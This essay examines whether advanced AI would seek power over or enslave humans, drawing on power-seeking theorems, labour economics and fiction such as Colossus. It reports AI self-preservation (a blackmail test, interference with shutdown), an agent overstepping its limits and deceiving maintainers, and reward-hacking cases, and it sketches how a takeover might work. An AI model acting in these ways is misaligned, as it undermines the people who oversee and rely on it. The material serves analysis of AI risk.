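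The chess example doesn't fully support Boudry's argument, because a chess program represents only a board and 32 pieces, not the person who might unplug it. He and Friederich acknowledge that such programs lack "situational awareness", meaning an understanding of what they are and how they affect the world, and that developers have strong incentives to build systems that have it. A system with that understanding could work out which traits its developers were selecting for and pretend to have them, which a puppy can't do with its breeder. Boudry and Friederich answer that a machine would hide selfish aims only if it already had some, so the pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair reply to an argument about evolution, but selfish-looking aims may have another source.

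### How a harmless goal can lead to power

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would tend to protect themselves whatever their purpose, unless someone built them not to. Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) to the claim, now called instrumental convergence, that very different final goals give reason for the same intermediate aims. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence* compares these aims to stopping for petrol, which almost all drivers have to do wherever they are going.

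Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose it can plan ahead and its only goal is for its owner to get a cup. It estimates a 2% chance that someone will switch it off on the way to the café. Disabling the switch would remove that risk, so the robot has a reason to disable it even if it doesn't fear death. More money would also help, because the robot could take a taxi or pay a second café to open early. It also has a reason to stop its owner from reprogramming it to fetch tea, since it would then bring no coffee. If the owner would object to any of this, the robot has a reason to hide its plans.

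The reasoning is valid, but it depends on the robot caring about nothing except coffee. A robot that also cared about its owner's wishes would leave the switch alone, because the owner's ability to turn it off would matter more than the coffee. Boudry adds, in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, that designers can tell the robot to fetch coffee only while it is running, and always subject to new instructions, so that switching it off doesn't make it fail. He would also reduce its reward to zero if it ever resisted shutdown.

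A trained system doesn't always learn what its developers ask for, even when the request is sensible. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, collects examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to pursue the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent earned rewards for seeing fewer dry tomato plants, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

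Thorstad points out that such agents were very simple, and he thinks language models understand people too well to make mistakes on that scale. Russell had imagined a machine that, asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with that aim, and asked whether it would do this. It refused, saying it wanted to save lives and prevent suffering. The answer shows that the model could tell what a reasonable person would want, but it is weaker evidence of what a model would do in the middle of a long task when nobody is asking about its ethics.

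Thorstad's main objection is that the argument conflates claims of very different strength. Power may be useful to an agent that never pursues it, and an agent may pursue some power without seeking so much that humanity permanently loses its own. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To argue that machines would take over because power is useful to them, proponents must also show that machines would care so little about the harm that they would go ahead anyway.

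### The power-seeking theorem

Some researchers have tried to replace such stories with proofs. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), and a small example shows how it works.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to a single room, where it will stay forever. The second leads to three rooms, and the agent can settle in whichever it likes best. Nobody knows what it likes, so we give the four rooms random values, with no ties. The agent takes the door that leads to its favourite room. Each room is equally likely to be the favourite, and three of the four are behind the second door, so the agent chooses that door three times in four.

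If the first room stands for being switched off, and the other three for things the agent could do if it kept running, staying on is the better choice under three quarters of the possible rankings, although none of them includes a desire to survive. With *n* rooms behind the second door, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99% for 99 rooms.

The theorem defines a position's power as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average, across all the goals it might have. If room values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck with one room can expect a value of 1/2. An agent that can pick the better of two can expect 2/3, and one that can pick the best of three can expect 3/4. By this definition, an agent with more options has more power, even if it has never thought about power.

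Turner and his colleagues prove a general version for Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They start with any assignment of rewards and shuffle which state gets which. If the options one action leaves open include a copy of the options another leaves open, at least as many shuffles favour the first action as favour the second. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. So most reward functions make it best to stay alive in the long run, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

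The original proof showed that at least half of the shuffles favour avoiding shutdown. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised this bound to three quarters for a small example much like the one with the doors. They add that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying at once the best choice for Pac-Man.

### What the theorem leaves open

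The share of possible goals that favor seeking power can differ from the probability that a trained system has such a goal. Thorstad gives the example of meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped those values, he would rob her. If we added blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling the values would make him a criminal, yet he is no more likely to commit a crime than before. He got his values from his upbringing rather than at random, and developers don't assign values at random either. Turner and his colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but they suspect that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

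The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of many connected states where the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. In the two-door example, we could replace the single switched-off room with ten sheep-counting rooms. Ten of the thirteen rooms would then be harmless, and an agent with random values would choose the harmless door 77% of the time. That reasoning implies that we could make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. More plausibly, an intelligent agent would see that the ten rooms are much the same and value them similarly. But then we can't learn much about its behaviour by counting rooms, either here or in the original case.

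The theorem also covers ideal agents that always choose the best action in a fully known world, unlike real systems. Turner now says on his website, TurnTrout, that this focus on optimal behaviour is misleading for thinking about alignment. He and his colleagues only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at others' expense, and wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power, in their sense, disempowers anyone else.

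In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow tests the random-goals idea more generally by asking what a rational agent would do if its desires were picked at random. He finds that it would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and keep more options open, but only in the sense that it would make them more often than if it picked blindly. Gallow thinks these tendencies give weak support at best for expecting catastrophe. Thorstad reports that Gallow also says taking power away from people might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to deal with.

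Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to repair the argument in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and prove, under simplifying assumptions, that such an agent is still likely to avoid shutdown when it meets the choice in a new situation. This partly answers Thorstad, since an agent with any of these goals can behave perfectly in training. How far the result applies to a large language model depends on how well the assumptions fit.

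Tarsney also partly defends the claim that power is useful for most goals, but shows that we often can't say which of two options gives more power until we know what the agent wants. A ship gives more power than a library to someone who wants to cross the sea, but less to someone who wants to learn Greek. This problem shrinks as an agent's chance of absolute power grows, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could have both. So the prediction that a machine will seek power is more useful for a machine with a real chance of taking over than for one choosing between ordinary advantages.

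The proofs therefore answer Pinker, Zador and LeCun on one point, by showing that avoiding shutdown can be useful to a machine even if it has no evolutionary history or human personality. Whether actual systems develop such aims is a question for experiment. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly says that the critics' arguments change what the evidence has to show but do not remove the concern.

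### What AI systems have done

One widely discussed test put Claude in charge of email at a fictional company whose new technology chief planned to replace it that afternoon. The model found evidence in his inbox that he was having an affair and threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the plan. Boudry considers this role-play, because language models learn to continue stories and the people who wrote this one had filled it with hints pointing to blackmail. He still thinks a system this easily drawn into acting out deception shouldn't have free access to anyone's email or bank account.

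A reader of Human Progress then sent Boudry a paper in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to. Boudry, who had not yet read all of it, replied that the same models comply perfectly when the wording changes, so they can't have a stable wish to stay alive. He is probably right that a figure that depends so heavily on wording doesn't measure a lasting desire. But an agent can resist shutdown without such a desire, as the coffee robot does when it disables its off switch to complete one errand.

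Role-play is a less natural explanation for the agent that posted malicious code on GitHub while the AI Security Institute was testing it. The agent was working on a real website, and it tried to deceive the people who ran the project so that it could complete a challenge. We would expect this from a system that puts finishing its task above staying within its limits. Like an employee who borrows a colleague's password to meet a deadline, the agent may have broken the rules to finish its work without wanting power over anyone.

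Training can encourage shortcuts. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another program, scores a system's attempts, and training reinforces whatever scored well. Thorstad describes a system meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its score depended on how high the top of the red brick was when the system let go, so it learned to stand the brick on end and let it fall.

Cases like this complicate the comparison with dogs. A breeder selects for whatever wins at the show, so if a dog can win by studying the judges, the breeder may end up with a dog that is good at that. People can likewise have full control over which AI models survive and still select for a trait they didn't choose. This prediction comes from a model of training and doesn't establish how strong the effect will be in future systems.

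The GitHub case shows that a current system can overstep its limits to finish a task, and the Lego case shows that training can reward something other than what the developers intended. Neither requires hostility or a survival instinct. But no system in these cases tried to govern anyone. Even in the blackmail test, which used a fictional scenario, the model sought control over only one man's decision for one afternoon.

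### Power without subjects

Even if a future machine did pursue power on a large scale, it might not want to rule people. An agent alone on an empty planet, with plenty of fuel and nobody to switch it off, would have a great deal of power in Turner's sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger, describes a machine that wants only to make paperclips. It does not hate people, but they are made of atoms it could use, so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips. Such a machine would have reason to kill people rather than rule them. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes Yudkowsky's passage about the atoms in a 2016 reply and agrees with it, although he rejects Yudkowsky's larger conclusion.

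A superintelligent machine would also have no obvious reason to keep people for company. The writer Noah Smith, whom Boudry quotes, expects such machines to subjugate people and then treat them as well-cared-for pets. Boudry asks why they would want pets at all. People evolved to enjoy having animals around, just as they evolved a taste for dominance, and a machine could easily lack both traits.

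Tarsney, one of the few philosophers in this debate to mention enslavement, lists it alongside wiping people out as something a superintelligence might do so that humanity could never threaten its power. But killing people would be enough to achieve this, so the machine would need a further reason to keep them alive, such as a need for their labour.

A machine's goal might also involve people directly. A machine that wanted human approval would need humans to give it, and one assigned to protect people would need them to exist. Either might confine or control people without wanting power for its own sake. A machine trained to seek high scores from human graders might try to control the graders, but it could instead take over the computer that records the scores, and then it would not need the graders.

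People can be subject to a machine's unchecked will, as a tenant without a lease is to a landlord's, even if the machine has no wish to rule them. A coffee-fetching robot powerful enough to ensure that nobody could ever interfere with its errand could also overrule its owner about everything else, even if it never demanded anything of him and kept bringing the coffee.

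## Whether human slaves would be worth keeping

A machine with power over people would put them to work only if it gained something from their work. Aristotle applied the same reasoning to human masters in the *Politics*, where he explained why households had slaves and said that masters would not need them if shuttles wove by themselves. To him, self-working tools existed only in myth, like the walking tripods made by the god Hephaestus, but a superintelligence would probably have such tools.

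It might still use people if they were cheap enough. Suppose a captive's work is worth *V* a day, his food and shelter cost *U*, and guarding him costs *G*. Let *M* be the profit the machine would make if it spent *U* + *G* on more machines instead. Forced labour pays only if

*V* − *U* − *G* > *M*

Suppose a superintelligent machine has a human slave who does $100 of work a day and costs $20 to keep and $30 to guard. His $50 profit would have satisfied most slave owners in history. But if the same $50 spent on robots and electricity bought $200 of work, the profit would be $150, so the machine would make $100 a day less by keeping him. Making him grow his own food wouldn't remove the cost of feeding him, because his field would take up land and sunlight that the machine could use for something else.

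### The energy in a human body

Physical labour is the easiest kind of work to price. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 million joules, an average of 97 watts, which is roughly what an old-fashioned light bulb uses. A labourer who delivers 75 watts of muscle power for eight hours does 0.6 kilowatt-hours of work. That much electricity costs 12 cents at 20 US cents a kilowatt-hour.

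The labourer returns less than a fifth of his food energy as work. His 0.6 kilowatt-hours of work would be about a quarter of the energy in a 2,000-kilocalorie diet, which is 2.3 kilowatt-hours, but he could not work that hard on so little food. Wheeler (2017), in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, says the human body is only about 25% efficient at turning food into useful energy. At that rate, the work alone uses slightly more than 2,000 kilocalories and leaves nothing for the other sixteen hours of the day. Someone working that hard needs 3,000 kilocalories or more.

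The machines in *The Matrix* get even less, because they keep people asleep in pods and harvest their heat. Morpheus says in the film that a human body produces "over 25,000 BTUs of body heat", but he doesn't say over what period. If he means a day, that is about 6,300 kilocalories, while Ward, in *Science Behind the Fiction*, estimates that a resting 185-pound person burns about 1,350.

Body heat is also hard to turn into useful work. The maximum fraction that any heat engine can convert is the temperature difference it works across divided by the higher temperature, measured from absolute zero. For a body at 37 °C in a room at 20 °C, that is 17/310, or about 5.5%. So the machines could get at most about 5 watts from a person who eats 97 watts' worth of food. A generator that burned the food directly at 60% efficiency, which Wheeler gives as achievable, would produce 58 watts.

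A colder world would raise the 5.5% limit, but the machines could never get more energy out of a person than they put in as food. They would also have to power the pods and the simulation. Ward concludes that they would do better to burn the food and let everyone die. The Spanish science magazine Mètode recommends solar panels. Morpheus says that the machines have "a form of fusion", which would make the pods unnecessary.

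Wheeler repeats a rumour that the filmmakers first meant the machines to use human brains as processors, which would have been a much better reason to keep people, but that a studio executive thought audiences wouldn't understand it. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and it uses about 20 watts. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ on 700 watts. If those estimates are right, a brain does far more computation per watt than the chip. But nobody knows how to run other software on a brain, and the people in the film already need their brains to experience the simulation.

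A machine would have no reason to keep people for their energy. If captives were worth keeping, it would be for their manual or mental labor.

### Warwick's labour camps

Kevin Warwick, then professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, made the most literal prediction of machine slavery by an academic. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, a 1997 article in the *Times Higher Education*, he told readers to be ready for "a life of slavery, with human farms and maybe even human pets". He reasoned that humans dominate the earth because of their intelligence, that machines would become more intelligent than humans, and that people would depend too heavily on networked machines to switch them off.

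Warwick described that life in "In the Year 2050", a chapter of his book *In the Mind of the Machine*. Andrew (1999), reviewing the book in *Kybernetes*, calls it a slightly revised version of Warwick's earlier *March of the Machines*. Jim Fehlinger (1999) copied long passages of the chapter into an email discussion. In them, machines select some humans at birth to be general labourers, castrate them, and trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. The labourers start work at 12 and do almost 16 hours of hard physical work a day. They sleep in camps with very little light and just enough heat to keep them alive. Most are worn out by 27 or 28, and the machines send them to an incinerator. A few wild humans survive, and they live mostly underground because the machines gas whole regions to kill them.

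The machines keep labourers because people can follow simple spoken orders, though slowly, and can work on rough ground or climb into awkwardly shaped places. This reason at least names something that people might do better than machines. But it assumes that machines able to run the planet and operate on brains can't build a robot that climbs. The machines must also feed each labourer for 12 years before he does any work, which is 43% of his life if he dies at 28. By removing abstract thought, they destroy much of what makes a human worker more useful than a mule.

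Hal Finney (1999), a programmer who replied to Fehlinger, accepted that such a world was possible but objected that Warwick had cast machines as the villains. People had already worked prisoners to death in gulags and concentration camps. Finney thought it at least as plausible that a human dictatorship would do so again, or that people would enslave intelligent machines. He invited readers to replace "machines" with the name of any ethnic group and see how the prediction sounded.

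Finney was right that being a machine does not imply cruelty, but his comparison with an ethnic group supports only that point. A superintelligence would differ from every human group in its abilities, which affects whether it would benefit from keeping slaves. The gulags are evidence against Warwick's scenario. Soviet officials used prisoners to dig canals because they had too few machines, and the rulers in Warwick's scenario would not have that shortage.

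Much of the press treated Warwick as a showman and mocked him without addressing the weak point in his scenario, which is that the machines had no good reason to want human labour. Salon's *Professor cyborg* recounts how in 1998 he had an electronic capsule implanted in his arm that made doors open as he approached, which *The Guardian* called "a stunt in cybernetics". He hoped that people could keep up with machines by connecting their brains to them. The Register's *Captain Cyborg plans to milk you, human scum* (2008) mocked him for still predicting that people would become a subspecies, as cows are now.

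### A bargain between unequal workers

Economists argue that even a worker who is worse at everything has something to offer. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 circuit boards or 20 chairs, while a person can make one circuit board or one chair. The machine takes three minutes to make a chair, and could make five circuit boards in that time. The person gives up only one circuit board to make a chair. If the person trades a chair to the machine for three circuit boards, both are better off, because the person gets three boards instead of the one he could have made, and the machine gives up three boards for the chair instead of five.

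The economist David Ricardo made the principle of comparative advantage famous in 1817. According to this principle, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, as long as its lead is bigger in some tasks than in others. People sometimes take this as a guarantee that humans will always be worth employing.

The principle sets a maximum on what the person earns, but no minimum. The machine won't trade more than five circuit boards for a chair, because it could make the chair itself in the time it takes to make five boards. An hour of the person's work is therefore worth at most three minutes of the machine's time. While such machines are scarce, three minutes might be worth a lot. But a machine worker is software, and its owner can copy it onto every new computer or robot. As copies multiply, the price of an hour of machine work should fall towards the cost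 of running one more copy for an hour. If that cost is 20 cents, the person's hour is worth at most one cent.

A slave owner could take the whole cent an hour that a worker produced, but no more. Someone working one of Warwick's 16-hour days would produce 16 cents' worth of chairs. If his food cost a dollar a day, his owner would lose 84 cents daily, plus the cost of any guards.

Restrepo finds a similar maximum for a whole economy. He assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defines as the knowledge of how to do all valuable work with computers and the machinery they control. He also assumes computing power keeps growing. In his model, wages come to depend on the computing power needed to replicate a person's work. People can still earn money, because a computer doing their work can't do something else at the same time, but nobody will pay them more than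 the computer would cost.

Restrepo explains why machines wouldn't leave any essential task entirely to people, even though each side often specialises in one good in textbook examples of comparative advantage. The number of people is limited, so if people alone made chairs, the supply of chairs would stop growing while everything else multiplied. Machines would then start making chairs too, and their costs would set the price.

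The human contribution then becomes a tiny share of the total. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. Even if each brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, eight billion people would add less than one part in 10²⁶. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the world of his model "we would not be missed".

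### A thousand times more workers

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, shows how copied workers could push pay below the cost of staying alive. He starts with a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ

Here *Y* is output, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and railways, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a* and *b* are positive and add up to no more than 1. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output that one more worker produces. Differentiating the formula with respect to labour gives

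wage = *a* × *A* × *L*ᵃ⁻¹ × *K*ᵇ

Because *a* is less than 1, the exponent on *L* is negative, so wages fall as labour grows. Economists often put capital's share of income at about a third, which makes *b* 1/3 and *a* 2/3. If AGI could do any job a person can, and copies of it multiplied the supply of labour by 1,000 while capital and technology stayed the same, wages would be multiplied by 1,000 to the power of −1/3, which is one tenth. Someone who earned $30 an hour would then earn $3. Total output would rise a hundredfold, and the owners of the machines would receive most of the gain.

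Barnett warns that this version is too simple, because AGI would also help people build factories and invent things. With the same exponents, wages would return to their old level if capital also grew 1,000 times, or if technology improved tenfold. He thinks this progress may keep wages high for many years, but in the long run he expects invention to run into physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

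When invention slows, land and energy become the constraint, since nobody can multiply them by investing. If land earned a tenth of all income, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital would halve wages. In the past, starvation kept wages from staying below subsistence for long, because hungry populations shrank and workers became scarcer. Machines would remove that limit, because they need electricity instead of food and might keep working for less than it costs to feed a person. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

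Barnett doesn't predict that people will starve, because they could live on investments, government support or charity. All three depend on people keeping their property or on somebody powerful wanting to help them, and a hostile takeover could end both. He acknowledges that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

However, Barnett's argument is reassuring about the prospect of forced labour. If wages are below subsistence, a person's work is worth less than his food, so a slave would cost his owner more than he produced. A machine in that economy would have a much stronger reason to seize farmland than to enslave people.

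### Why people may not go the way of horses

People who doubt that human work will keep its value often mention horses, which lost their jobs to engines despite any comparative advantage they may have had. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, replies to them and to Barnett. He says Barnett's model treats machines as perfect substitutes for people, which would require a machine to replace the same number of people in every task. A machine that replaced ten software engineers would also have to replace exactly ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. If it replaced 1,000 engineers but only two economists, people would still have something to specialise in. He points out that even people with and without college degrees are not perfect substitutes for each other.

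Tabarrok argues that horses had no such niche because engines beat them by about the same margin at every job. Horses also couldn't use new technology, whereas farmers stayed in business when the price of food fell because tractors let each of them grow far more. He also argues that people will own the machines, so they will spend some of the new wealth on things that other people make or do, such as handmade goods and restaurant service.

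Tabarrok concedes that none of this guarantees good wages. People may produce more chairs per hour and still earn less if chairs become cheap enough. His worst case is fairly expensive robots with roughly human intelligence, which would replace many workers without adding much to technological progress or incomes.

Restrepo has a separate reason for optimism. In his model, total wages can't fall below their level before AGI, because a small group of workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce things the old way and earn at least what they earned before. Competition makes the economy as productive as possible, so these workers must be worth at least that much outside the zone too. He acknowledges that this holds only if labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. In Benzell and Fradkin's podcast *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economist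 Seth Benzell objects that a very powerful AI might take resources such as wood first and leave people in the zone with nothing to work with. Benzell still thinks it about 70% likely that average wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today.

If these optimists are right, human labour will stay valuable, and a machine might have more reason to force people to work. But much of the demand they describe comes from people who own property and spend money. Restrepo expects some jobs, such as hospitality and live performance, to remain human because automating them would be a poor use of computing power. In Fortune's (2026) summary, he thinks most work isn't important enough to bother replacing. A machine that had taken everyone's property would have little use for waiters or singers, because there would be no human customers.

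Tabarrok's first point would still apply after a takeover. A machine that was a thousand times better than people at engineering but only twice as good at repairing pipes might still leave the pipes to them. Even then, keeping a captive plumber would be worthwhile only if his work was worth more than the food and guards he required.

### Why nobody hires ants

Katja Grace (2023) thinks ants could do many things that people would gladly pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops and carrying glue into cracks. She is disputing the line "We don't trade with ants", a common reply to the hope that a superintelligence would find people useful. Jonathan Cook relies on a similar comparison when he expects a superintelligence to have no more regard for us than we have for ants.

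Grace estimates what ants might charge for cleaning. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5 to make the job attractive. A colony of meat ants can strip the carcass of a 1.5-kilogram animal in about three weeks, or around 70 grams a day. The floor of a small cafeteria probably collects less than 50 grams of crumbs, so the ants could clean it for $5 a day. Light cleaning by people in the US costs around $35 an hour. These rough guesses only have to show that a bargain could exist.

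We don't trade with ants because we can't explain a bargain to them. They can't understand the task or the payment, and they may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes. If they could understand even a message as simple as "leave the kitchen and we'll put honey in the garden", both sides would benefit. A superintelligence could talk to us, so the main obstacle to trading with ants wouldn't apply.

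Grace concedes that machines may eventually do everything that people can, whereas ants can do things that we can't. At some point, she writes, we will be less useful to AI than ants could be to us if they could communicate. She adds that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way, which spares the stronger side the trouble of killing it. That would give people a reason to expect terms of surrender, but not to expect that machines would put them to work.

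Her argument also implies that people would be easier to enslave than ants. Nobody can order an ant to clean a pipe or threaten it if it refuses, so ants are as hard to force into service as they are to hire. People understand both offers and threats, so a machine that needed their work would pay or coerce them depending on which took fewer resources.

### While machines still need human hands

A machine might gain power before it could do without people. People make the chips that AI systems run on, wire and cool the buildings that house them, and repair the power stations that supply their electricity. Butler thought this dependence would last forever. Even if it lasts only a few decades, forced labour could make economic sense during that time.

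Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives a reason to expect such a period. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that things people find easy, such as walking across a room or picking up a cup, are often very hard for computers, which do arithmetic easily. Bara adds this difference to Restrepo's model. In Bara's example, replacing an hour of work takes 10¹⁴ computer operations if the work is mental and 10²¹ if it is physical. With computing power growing by about 22% a year, machines take over the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. In between, people still receive half of all income.

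The 92-year estimate is not reliable. Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations a second, but his example treats it as 10²² operations a year. With that corrected, his formula gives about six years. He also counts only about half a million full-time workers. For a world workforce of roughly 3.5 billion, the corrected figure would be about 50 years, or about 25 if computing power grew twice as fast. None of these figures includes the time needed to build the robots. The example still illustrates how machines could surpass people at planning long before they could replace them in physical work such as plumbing.

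During such a period, *V* could be high because a skilled electrician might be irreplaceable, and *M* could be low because an extra dollar spent on robots would buy little if nobody could build good ones. *R.U.R.* ends in a similar situation, with the robots ordering the last man alive to rediscover the formula they need.

A machine that needed human electricians would be vulnerable to them. They could stop work or damage the equipment, and guarding them closely would take either robots, which are scarce, or other people, who might change sides. Paying them might be easier. An AI system can already hire people online without their knowing who is employing them or what the work is for. The machine would have more reason to use force if it couldn't pay, or if workers refused because they knew what they were building. It would also have reason to replace them as soon as it could, since every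 worker it depended on could threaten its plans.

### Reasons to keep people that have nothing to do with work

A superintelligence might want people as a source of knowledge. Humans are the product of a long evolutionary history, and a machine might not be able to reconstruct everything about them from books and scans. Jean-Paul Van Belle of the University of Cape Town gives a similar reason, which he calls the insurance principle, in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026). Under this principle, an advanced mind would guard older species in case it lost something it couldn't recreate, such as experiences that need a biological body. But curiosity or insurance might require only a few thousand people, whom a machine could keep as a zoo keeps rare animals.

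Van Belle also suggests that a superintelligence might treat people well in the hope that its own, more powerful successors would treat it well in turn. He calls this "recurprocity", from "recursive" and "reciprocity", and rates his confidence in it as high, though he says these ratings are subjective and that no empirical evidence supports his list. But a successor would have no obvious reason to reward its predecessor for kindness to people unless it already cared about such kindness.

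People could also be useful in bargaining. A machine that had not defeated every government might hold hostages, as human armies have. If several powerful machines existed and one of them cared about people, another might keep some people alive to bargain with it. Wheeler proposes something similar in a fan theory that tries to make sense of the plot of *The Matrix*. He imagines that the machines' law requires everything in their society to have a purpose, and that some machines object to killing humans. Using people as batteries gives every human an official purpose, however wasteful, and so prevents a civil war among the machines. Human institutions also keep inefficient arrangements because rival factions can't agree on anything better.

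A machine might also simply prefer that people exist. Eight billion people consume food energy at about 97 watts each, or 0.8 trillion watts in total, which is less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But crops capture sunlight very inefficiently, and farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land. A machine that could draw on the whole solar system might therefore spare humanity out of a slight preference, while one confined to the Earth would have to give up much more to do so.

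### Useful in the way that chickens are useful

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that people who search for reasons to keep humans are reasoning backwards from the outcome they want. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. Chess programs, for example, now play worse with human help than alone. Some people reply that a superintelligence would benefit from human points of view because they would differ from its own, but Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it could design artificial minds that differed far more from one another than people do.

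*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* gives the example of a machine that values symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, but the machine would have no reason to keep us because it could rearrange our atoms into far more symmetrical objects. Even if it had an odd notion of symmetry that only human bodies satisfied, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using as few resources as possible. The paper applies the same reasoning to machines that value truth or beauty, which sound kinder than symmetry but don't involve caring about people either.

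One comparison is with farmed chickens. Hens are very useful to us because we have no cheaper way to make eggs. Factory farms keep them in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Farmers have also bred hens that lay faster, and meat chickens with breasts so large that some can't walk. An animal's usefulness may also be temporary. Companies are trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed, there will be far fewer cows.

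The argument assumes a machine that pursues a single aim as far as it can, and a machine with several weaker aims might leave people alone. But the case of the chickens is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that being useful would keep them safe. Human slave owners also depended on their slaves, yet they worked many of them to death.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some farmed hens get better lives because some people with power care about hens as well as eggs. A machine that valued people only for their output would have no reason to give them more than they needed to produce it. It might well house its workers as Warwick imagined, with just enough heat to keep them alive.

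## How open rule over humanity could be set up and kept

Warwick's labourers obey because machines already control everything around them. A real machine would first need a way to make people obey. It could threaten them, manage the economy they depend on, or slowly become indispensable. Human rulers could also use obedient machines to subdue everyone else. In all four cases people live in the real world, although they may not know who is in charge.

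### Colossus and its missiles

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the United States gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles. The government expects a machine without fear or temper to be safer than a general. In the film, Colossus sits inside a mountain with its own reactor, behind a zone of radiation that would kill anyone who tried to get in. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has made sure that nobody can switch it off, so that an enemy agent can't disable it.

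Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the link out of fear, each computer launches a missile at the other side. The governments restore the link, but Colossus can stop only the missile heading for Texas, and the other destroys a Soviet town. Colossus later broadcasts its terms to the world, offering people "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". It promises to end war, famine and disease if they obey, and says they will lose only their pride.

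A ruler like this needs the missiles, a protected power supply, and enough cameras and phone lines to know what people are doing. It doesn't need a robot army, because people carry out its orders. Suppose obeying an order costs a government *C*, and disobeying would bring a loss of *L* with probability *p*. The government does better to obey if

*p* × *L* > *C*

If losing a city would be 1,000 times as bad as carrying out the machine's order, a 0.2% chance of losing it if they refuse is reason enough for people to obey. The machine also has to do almost nothing to maintain the threat as long as nobody defies it.

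Forbin's side tries to disarm the missiles by having technicians swap the triggers for dummies during routine maintenance, but Colossus notices and detonates warheads in their silos. The makers can't undo what they built because the defenses meant to stop an enemy from disabling the deterrent now stop them too.

The bargain still has weak points. A machine that can only destroy cities can't plausibly threaten to do so over something as minor as a badly welded pipe, so it needs smaller punishments. Colossus has individuals shot, but it relies on people to shoot them, and they could refuse. If its demands grew until obeying was nearly as bad as the punishment, people would have little to lose by resisting. A machine without robots would also depend on its subjects to maintain its weapons. Modern warheads, for example, contain tritium, which must be replaced because half of it decays about every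 12 years.

A real machine would first have to get such weapons. Jake Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, lists three ways AI could gain military power. It could seize the weapons armies already have, build its own, or persuade or frighten commanders into standing down. His example of the third is controlling America's nuclear arsenal, which is roughly what Colossus does.

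Steckler once commanded a company in the US military and was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. People operate most military equipment, lock it up when they aren't using it, and keep it off the internet. Even drones need someone to switch them on or load them onto a catapult. Armies also replace old technology slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Pentagon's nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019.

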